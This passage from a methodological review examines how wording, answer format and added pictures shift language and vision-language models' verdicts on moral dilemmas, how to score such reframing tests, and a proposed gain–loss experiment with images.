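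That rate somewhat overstates the effect of the format, because a model had two chances to fail and because the test started only from correct answers, some of which may have been lucky guesses. Still, Fan and colleagues found a matching change inside the models when they traced how information flowed from each part of the picture to the answer. The relevant object's share of that flow fell from 19% with open questions to 12% with yes-or-no questions and 13% with multiple choice. Examined separately, the wording of the question influenced attention about three times as much as the added answer instructions. They also ran tests in which they steered attention back towards the open-ended pattern, and they conclude from these that misplaced attention is the main cause of the errors.

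Yang and colleagues required a yes or no, and Liu and colleagues required a letter. Moral dilemmas also often depend on how many people are in danger and where they are. Fan and colleagues would expect a VLM to use a picture badly under these conditions, but their questions were factual, so we can only guess that the same thing happens with moral ones. Repeating the lives-saved experiment with open-ended answers could test this by showing whether the models respond to the numbers again.

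### Adding pictures to a story

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its dilemmas from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids in conflict with people. In one scene, an android can get information that would help protect humans, but only by shooting another android. The researchers gave 12 models both the scene and a short text version of the choice. They listed the options in every possible order equally often, which prevents a preference for the first option from distorting the results.

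Nine of the 12 models chose to shoot significantly less often in the game version. GPT-4.1 mini went from shooting every time to never shooting. Li and colleagues used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1), but all nine results are also significant at the usual 0.05 level. The other three models had chosen to shoot in fewer than 4% of their answers to the text, so their rates could hardly drop further.

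The game version changes the dilemma as well as the medium, because it adds dialogue and the story so far. To separate these influences, the researchers added dialogue and screenshots to the short text one at a time. The table shows how often seven of the models chose to shoot, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Short text | With dialogue | With images | With both | Game version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
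| o3 | 87% | 64% | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77% | 27% | 14% | 31% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 14% | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 7% | 26% | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% | 53% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Images changed the choices of the larger commercial models, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but in GPT-4o dialogue alone had practically the same effect as images alone, and in Gemma and Mistral Small 3.2 it had a much larger effect. Any extra material that makes the other android seem like a particular individual might make a model reluctant to shoot. For Mistral Small 3.1, dialogue and images each lowered the rate slightly but together nearly doubled it, so their effects don't simply add up.

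Two further checks address concerns from earlier experiments. Replacing the game's character names with generic ones caused no consistent shift, which is some evidence that the models were not recalling the game. Rewriting the prompts in the third person changed the rate significantly in 13 of 35 comparisons, but the direction varied between models. Whether a dilemma is about "you" or "Jim" has similarly unpredictable effects on human judgments.

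### Why pictures are hard to match

The *ABHBench* results show how easily a picture adds information to a story. Even a plain drawing has to specify details that the text left open, such as a worker's age and expression. A viewer might also judge the danger from the distance between the trolley and the workers.

These additions affect people's judgments. *MM-SCALE* contains 21,977 judgments of actions in pictured settings, and annotators recorded whether each judgment relied on the image (10,309 cases), the image and text together (7,641) or the text alone (4,027). In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. That sounds risky, but the picture shows a person suffering from the heat, a worried-looking older adult and a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral. An equivalent text version would have to include all of those details,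 and the writer would first have to notice that they mattered.

People don't always agree about a picture. One annotator's held-out ratings ranked two actions in the same order as the other two annotators' ratings about 72% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for the models. A VLM that changes its verdict when a picture replaces text may therefore be interpreting the picture differently from the researcher, as some people would.

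Faces also add social information. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of people in educational settings from text descriptions and from images. Its measured bias was negligible with text but rose sharply with images, particularly on race, socioeconomic status and health. A researcher who adds a portrait to a dilemma could therefore introduce a bias that the written version hardly triggered and mistake it for an effect of the medium.

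One remedy is to make many pictures of each dilemma and vary everything that should not matter. Yang and colleagues varied positions and backgrounds, so no single layout can explain their results. However, all their scenes look like a sandbox video game, so a viewer might reasonably suspect that nobody real is in danger, which the text version does not suggest.

The captions do not remove this difference. Yang and colleagues told the models to describe the scene directly and avoid phrases that refer to the image, so a caption presents the deaths as facts, while the picture presents them as part of a game. Some of the gap between caption and image could come from whether the model treats the deaths as real. Photographs of the same printed text, without any drawn scene, would help separate the effect of the artwork from that of reading text in an image.

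Gain–loss framing makes matching harder still. "Five of the six will live" and "one of the six will die" describe the same outcome, but an illustrator who follows the wording will draw five people walking away for the first and a body for the second. Both pictures are accurate, though each leaves out people the other shows. If Amit and Greene are right that people respond to what they visualise, the pictures could change human judgments much more than the words do, for reasons largely unrelated to wording.

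Numbers printed in an image can themselves influence a VLM's judgments. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) added numerical ratings to images and asked six VLMs to judge image quality. The ratings explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in the models' scores. In the disease problem, the sure option contains the number 200 in the gain frame and 400 in the loss frame. If a VLM answered the two frames differently when these numbers appeared in an image, it might be reacting to the larger number rather than to the mention of deaths. A problem in which half the people live and half die would avoid this, because both frames would contain the same number.

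### Gain–loss wording without pictures

No direct test has been run, so the nearest evidence comes from models that accept images but received gain–loss problems as text. The seven models tested by Zhang and colleagues include Qwen3-VL-235B, which changed its advice in about a fifth of matched cases. All seven also rated a decision as riskier, on average, when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the equivalent chance of success. The average rise was small, at 0.285 points, but it shows a shift in stance that counting changed recommendations could miss.

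The combined test is missing, but separate studies have tested two of the same models on reframed dilemmas and on dilemmas shown as images. GPT-4o-mini had a large framing gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, and it became less sensitive to the number of lives when Yang and colleagues put dilemmas into images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment when models had no extra information to read, and it was the steadiest in Yang and colleagues' study. Two models are far too few to show that one underlying weakness causes both problems, though these results fit that explanation.

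These results also do not show what would happen if a researcher combined the two changes. Pictures of survivors and bodies might add to the effect of the wording, but moving the problem into an image could shrink or eliminate the framing effect if VLMs give little weight to text inside images. LLaMA's answers suggest that this would be poor evidence of rationality. A model whose answers hardly change with whether one person or ten will die may also be insensitive to whether the text says "saved" or "die". An unchanged verdict would be stronger evidence of rationality in a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still responds to the number of lives when that number appears in an image.

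## How to score a reframing test

The simplest score for a reframing test is the flip rate. It depends on the effect of the new wording, the model's ordinary randomness, and how firmly the model favours one side.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model answers "yes" rather than "no" with probability p₁ in one frame and p₂ in the other, and each run is independent. The chance that the verdict flips between a run in one frame and a run in the other is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If both probabilities are 0.9, the frame has no effect, but the verdict still flips 18% of the time. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, it flips 42% of the time.

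Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, run each version of a dilemma twice to correct for random variation in the model's answers. They take the disagreement between versions and subtract the disagreement between repeats, averaged over both versions. For yes-or-no answers, the result is (p₁ − p₂)² on average, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model answers yes to the first and second versions.

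| Chance of "yes" in each frame | Flip rate | Disagreement between repeats | Excess | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% and 60% | 42% | 33% | 9% | 30 |
| 100% and 70% | 30% | 21% | 9% | 30 |

The second model flips more often than the last one, although only the last one responds to the frame.

Ning and Li developed the correction for a system that answers factual questions by searching web pages. When they gave it more pages to search, its answers to 400 questions differed in 21.1% of comparisons. But its answers differed in 10.9% of comparisons even when nothing had changed, so about half of the apparent effect was noise.

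Subtracting how often a model disagrees with itself on identical prompts can change how models compare. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to equivalent versions of logic problems. GPT-5-mini's answers disagreed in 32.9% of pairs and GPT-4.1's in 12.1%. But GPT-5-mini also disagreed with itself far more often than GPT-4.1 did on identical prompts, and after subtraction the difference was about 8 percentage points for both models.

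Both frames need repeats, because the noise floor depends on which frame is repeated. Suppose a model chooses the same option with probability 0.9 in the first frame and 0.6 in the second, so that its answers differ between frames 42% of the time. Repeating only the first frame gives a noise floor of 18% and an apparent excess of 24 percentage points. Repeating only the second gives a floor of 48% and an excess of −6 points. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which tests AI judges by reversing their rating scales, takes its main baseline from repeats of the normal scale. It also runs the reversed scale a second time to check whether the choice of baseline matters.

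An average noise floor can also hide large differences between cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges repeatedly chose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. They changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions, and one judge reached 56% on a single question. If a reframing test uses the unstable cases, an average floor measured on other cases will be too low.

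Ning and Li also count *stable flips*, in which both runs of one version agree and both runs of the other give the opposite answer. This is stricter than counting single flips, but two runs per version are too few for a close dilemma, because a model that answers at random would still produce a stable flip one time in eight. With five runs per version, that falls to about one in 500.

The excess squares the gap, so a 10-point shift appears as only 1%, and the direction of the shift is lost. The average gap shows the direction, but opposite shifts can cancel out. If a frame raises approval by 30 points in half of the dilemmas and lowers it by 30 in the rest, the average gap is zero, while the excess is 9%. A report should give both measures, along with the probability of "yes" in each frame.

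### Separating the stance from the answer format

Even a flip that exceeds the noise does not show what the model was responding to. If a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of pulling the lever? Answer yes or no", the answer may reflect approval of pulling the lever, but it may also reflect a bias towards the word "yes", the first option listed, or agreeing with the questioner.

Huang separated these possibilities by changing three features of the question independently:

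1. **Question polarity.** The question asks whether the model approves or opposes, so "yes" can express either side.
2. **Printed order.** The instruction lists "yes" first or "no" first.
3. **Answer labels.** The model answers with a letter. In some versions A stands for "yes", and in others it stands for "no".

Huang used every combination of polarity and order with yes-or-no answers, and every combination of all three features with letter answers. Averaging over these combinations cancels out the effects of the features not under study.

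Each comparison produces two probabilities. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses pulling the lever when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability that it endorses pulling the lever when "no" does. Huang then calculates

- stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Both z and b run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 95% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 55% of the time. Then z = 0.95 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.50, so the model leans towards pulling the lever, and b = 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, so it also has a substantial bias towards "yes". A researcher who asked each question once would get contradictory answers about 46% of the time and could not tell that the model had a fairly clear stance.

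*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* uses a similar formula that is easy to confuse with z. It adds the rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" and subtracts 1. In the lever example, the model says "yes" 95% of the time to one question and 45% to the other, so this formula gives 0.40, which is the bias.

Changing the order in which "yes" and "no" are printed splits the bias further, because a preference for a word stays the same while a preference for a position reverses. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to the second position. When "no" came first, the two preferences partly cancelled, and the bias shrank to roughly −0.5. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 43% of the matched sets of questions had a usable answer to every version.

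Some models pass the ordinary check, in which a researcher only reverses the question, but still favour the affirmative verdict when they answer with letters. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of −0.08 on the ordinary check, indistinguishable from zero, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42 when it answered with letters. Claude Sonnet 5 (0.07 and 0.26) and GPT-5.4 mini (0.01 and 0.22) showed the same pattern, also with reasoning off.

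It isn't clear why the preference appears only with letters. In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so the ordinary check measures only their combined effect. Something may offset the preference in yes-or-no questions, or the letters may elicit it.

The result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang repeated the test on Luna with fully rewritten questions, along the lines of "Do you pull the lever?" and "Do you leave it alone?", instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". The preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A bias towards the word "no" appeared instead, as that score moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The 0.42 therefore applies only to one kind of question, and a researcher should reverse questions in more than one way before calling a bias a property of the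 model.

The study included 1.35 million trials on ten models, some of them tested at several reasoning settings. The main analysis used 18 of the 20 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about vets. With so many trials, the estimates for each dilemma are precise, but the 18 dilemmas may still not represent moral questions in general. Huang calculated the margins of error by resampling dilemmas instead of individual answers, which takes this into account.

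Huang also measured stance with ratings and free text instead of yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A model's estimated stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these equivalent questions, much less than the largest yes-or-no biases. For free text, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other AI models classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The stances from free text correlated strongly with those from the ratings (median 0.87 across models and settings). Free text is therefore a practical alternative when a researcher doesn't need a one-word answer.

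### When a strong stance hides the effect

A frame has little room to change a verdict that is already close to certain. Huang calls this *saturation* and describes it with an S-shaped curve, p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here θ is the model's stance from the rating scales, m is how far the frame shifts it, and s is how gradually the answers change from "no" to "yes" as the stance changes.

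Suppose m and s are both 0.2. In an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), the model endorses the act 73% of the time in one frame and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 points. In a dilemma where it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%, a gap of 4 points. The frame shifts the stance by the same amount in both dilemmas, but a test made up of dilemmas like the second would make the model look almost unaffected by framing.

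A similar problem affects Chandramouli and Gernand's results on gain–loss framing. Across all versions of their scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between gain and loss wording fell from 30 points with no information cards to 8 points with four. But in both conditions, loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice to about an eighth of those under gain wording. The cards had made the safe option so popular that the same change in odds moved fewer choices. The smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the model became less susceptible to framing, though it may have, since odds are imprecise when nearly every answer is the same.

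One remedy is to compare dilemmas on which models' initial answers are equally firm. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does this to study how readily models give in to a user's suggestion. It ranks questions by how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, splits them into fifths, and compares flip rates within each fifth.

Huang's curve is another remedy, and it shows that a bias near zero can have different causes. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the answer word still had no detectable effect. That is fairly good evidence that the model resists this one influence. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small bias is much weaker evidence of resistance.

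Huang used the curve to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas, and the predictions were good on average but poor for individual dilemmas. The predicted average bias from the answer word was −0.44, and the observed bias was −0.49. For position, the predicted bias was −0.37 and the observed bias was −0.32, but reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The curve explains why strong stances hide framing effects, but researchers shouldn't rely on it to correct the score for a single dilemma.

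A model can reach perfect agreement by giving every prompt the same label. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to answer consistently across prompts, warns of this and therefore reports a measure of accuracy alongside agreement.

Contested dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so a reframing test needs other checks. Reversing the question detects a model that always answers "yes", because p₊ is then 1 and p₋ is 0, which gives a stance of zero and the largest possible bias. It doesn't detect a model that condemns every act, since that model correctly switches between "yes" and "no" and so has no bias. To detect that model, the researcher has to change the facts of the dilemma, as Yang and colleagues did by varying the number of lives an act would save or sacrifice. A model that gives the same verdict throughout may hold a strict principle, but its stability under rewording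 is then weak evidence of how it handles the details of a case.

### Refusals and unclear answers

Leaving refusals out of the score can hide a framing effect. Suppose a model gives 60 "yes" and 40 "no" answers in one frame, and 30 "yes" answers, 20 "no" answers and 50 refusals in the other. The refusal rate rises from 0 to 50%, but a score that leaves out refusals shows no difference, because 60% of the remaining answers are "yes" in both frames.

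The solution is to treat "yes", "no", "uncertain" and refusal as separate outcomes and report how often each occurs in each frame. Ning and Li's correction still works with more than two outcomes, because it only requires knowing whether two answers match.

A program that reads the answers can also miss some of them. Huang's program missed 2,400 of the 6,912 yes-or-no answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave at the highest reasoning setting. In all but one of the missed answers, the model had put the answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the formatting. The program read 78% of the answers to one version of the question but only 44% to another, so the missed answers were not a random sample. Including them reduced the measured bias from −0.18 to −0.13.

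AI judges can read free text, but they tend to assign a verdict even when a reply is uncertain. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, human annotators labelled 23 of 198 replies as uncertain, refused or invalid. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels 81% of the time overall but never used those categories. Huang's judges could record that a reply made no clear commitment, and sometimes did. When Huang checked 120 deliberately difficult replies by hand, the judges nearly always agreed with the human reading about which side a reply took, but less often about whether it took a side at all (88% for one judge and 78% for the other). People should therefore check a sample of the borderline replies.

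### How close is close enough

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two frames may have been too small to detect one. Showing that the difference is negligible requires an equivalence test, with the threshold for "negligible" chosen in advance.

Chandramouli and Gernand set their threshold at 10 percentage points and sorted the results into three groups:

- **Swayed:** the gap is at least 10 points, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
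- **Within the threshold:** the entire interval lies between −10 and 10 points.
- **Inconclusive:** neither of these is true.

They chose the 10-point threshold after an initial 360 runs and before the remaining 11,160. Two of their 24 combinations of model and card limit fell within 10 points, but none would have fallen within 5, and six would have fallen within 15.

The rule is also harder for undecided models to pass. The main comparison used about 120 runs per frame. If a model chose the safe option exactly half the time in both frames, the interval would extend roughly 12 points either way, so the result would be inconclusive even though the rates were identical. If the model chose the safe option 95% of the time in both frames, the interval would extend only about 6 points, and the model would pass. An undecided model would need around 190 runs per frame to pass, and more if the observed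 gap were not exactly zero. Without enough runs, the models most likely to pass are those with strong preferences, which leave little room for a framing effect.

A gap within the threshold can still be real. In Chandramouli and Gernand's regressions, which measure effects in odds, loss wording had a detectable effect in every model at every card limit, except in Qwen3 with two cards. Whether such an effect matters depends on what the model is used for. A 5-point shift might be tolerable in a chatbot that discusses philosophy but unacceptable in a system that helps allocate hospital beds.

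### People and models as subjects

A person's single "yes" or "no" to a dilemma does not show how likely they were to give the other answer. Separate calls to a model share no memory, so a researcher can ask the same question 100 times in each frame and estimate p₁ and p₂ for one model, which is impossible with one person.

Calling a model 100 times measures how much one respondent's answers vary, so the results can't be treated like answers from 100 different people. The fairest comparison is between how much the model's average answer changes across framings and how much people's average answer changes on the same dilemmas.

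Repeated calls also require the model to stay the same, but companies can change the models on their servers without notice. Huang sent identical prompts to three models twice, between a few days and four weeks apart. The answers matched in 97.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose answers vary more anyway. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, one measure of order bias roughly halved over seven weeks, while a measure of bias between "yes" and "no" stayed the same. Such changes, like the drift in GPT-4o's answers about the lever, are a reason to run all the frames at around the same time.

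Some tools also add text that the researcher never sees. By default, Anthropic's command-line program surrounded each question with more than 17,000 characters of software engineering instructions. Huang avoided this by sending the questions directly to the companies' servers.

### A proposed test for vision-language models

The following design is a proposal for the test that is still missing, which combines gain–loss wording with pictures.

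In each dilemma, the certain option would leave half the people alive and half dead, so that both frames use the same numbers. For example, 12 people are trapped in a flooding tunnel, and an engineer can close a gate that seals off half of it. In the gain frame, exactly 6 of the 12 will live if she closes the gate. If she leaves it open, there is a 50% chance that all 12 will live and a 50% chance that none will. In the loss frame, exactly 6 of the 12 will die if she closes the gate. If she leaves it open, there is a 50% chance that none will die and a 50% chance that all 12 will.

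| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Number who will live | Number who will die |
| Picture | Neutral: the tunnel and the gate, with no people | Matching: six survivors with the gain wording, six bodies with the loss wording |
| Option order | "Yes" first | "No" first |
| Question polarity | Is closing the gate morally permissible? | Is closing the gate morally impermissible? |

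Combining these gives 16 versions of each dilemma. Every version would include the full text as typed words, so the model would not have to get the facts from the picture.

The main result would be the gap between how often a model calls the act permissible under gain wording and under loss wording, averaged over option order and question polarity. This gap would be measured with neutral pictures and with matching ones. Suppose that with neutral pictures the model calls the act permissible in 68% of runs under gain wording and 60% under loss wording, a gap of 8 points. With matching pictures the figures are 74% and 46%, a gap of 28 points. The matching pictures would then have added 20 points to the gap. Running the same prompts without any picture would show whether a neutral picture also changes the effect of the wording.

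To check that the versions are equivalent, people who don't know the purpose of the test would each read one version and write down who lives, who dies, how certain each outcome is and who causes it. Others would describe the pictures without seeing the text. The researchers would rewrite or discard any dilemma whose descriptions differed between frames in a way that could matter morally. Each scene would need several drawings, so that one character's face or age could not account for the result.

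**Checking perception.** In separate conversations, the model would describe each picture and answer factual questions about it, such as how many people are in the tunnel. Each question should have both an open form and the yes-or-no form used for the verdicts, because Fan and colleagues found that a question's form changes how much attention a model gives to the relevant part of a picture. The main results should include the pictures the model gets wrong, and a second analysis should exclude them, since a model may misread one kind of picture more often than the other.

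**Repeating the baseline.** Sixty dilemmas, each with two paraphrases and 20 runs per version, would require 38,400 calls per model, which is feasible given that Huang used about 59,000 for each model and setting. The paraphrases matter more than additional runs because, in Huang's rating questions, random variation between runs typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between equivalent forms. Comparing the two paraphrases within a frame would show how often a trivial edit changes the verdict.

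Sixty dilemmas should be enough for a useful threshold. If the measured framing effect varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the average would be about 5 points. With 18 dilemmas it would be almost 10, and a 10-point threshold would be nearly useless. A few additional dilemmas would change the facts, for instance so that closing the gate saves 11 people instead of 6. These would identify models that give the same verdict regardless of the facts.

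To compare models with people, 600 people could each judge ten dilemmas, giving 1,500 judgments for every combination of wording and picture. Each person would see only one version of each dilemma, with the versions and their order chosen at random. This would separate the effect of wording from that of topic, which Chandramouli and Gernand's student survey did not do. Another group would answer the same versions twice, a week apart, to measure how often people change their verdicts even when the wording and picture stay the same.

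The researchers would publish the threshold, the rules for refusals and the main comparisons before collecting answers. They would also report each dilemma's results next to the model's stance on it, so readers could tell whether a small average gap came from dilemmas on which the model was nearly evenly split or from ones on which it strongly favored one answer.
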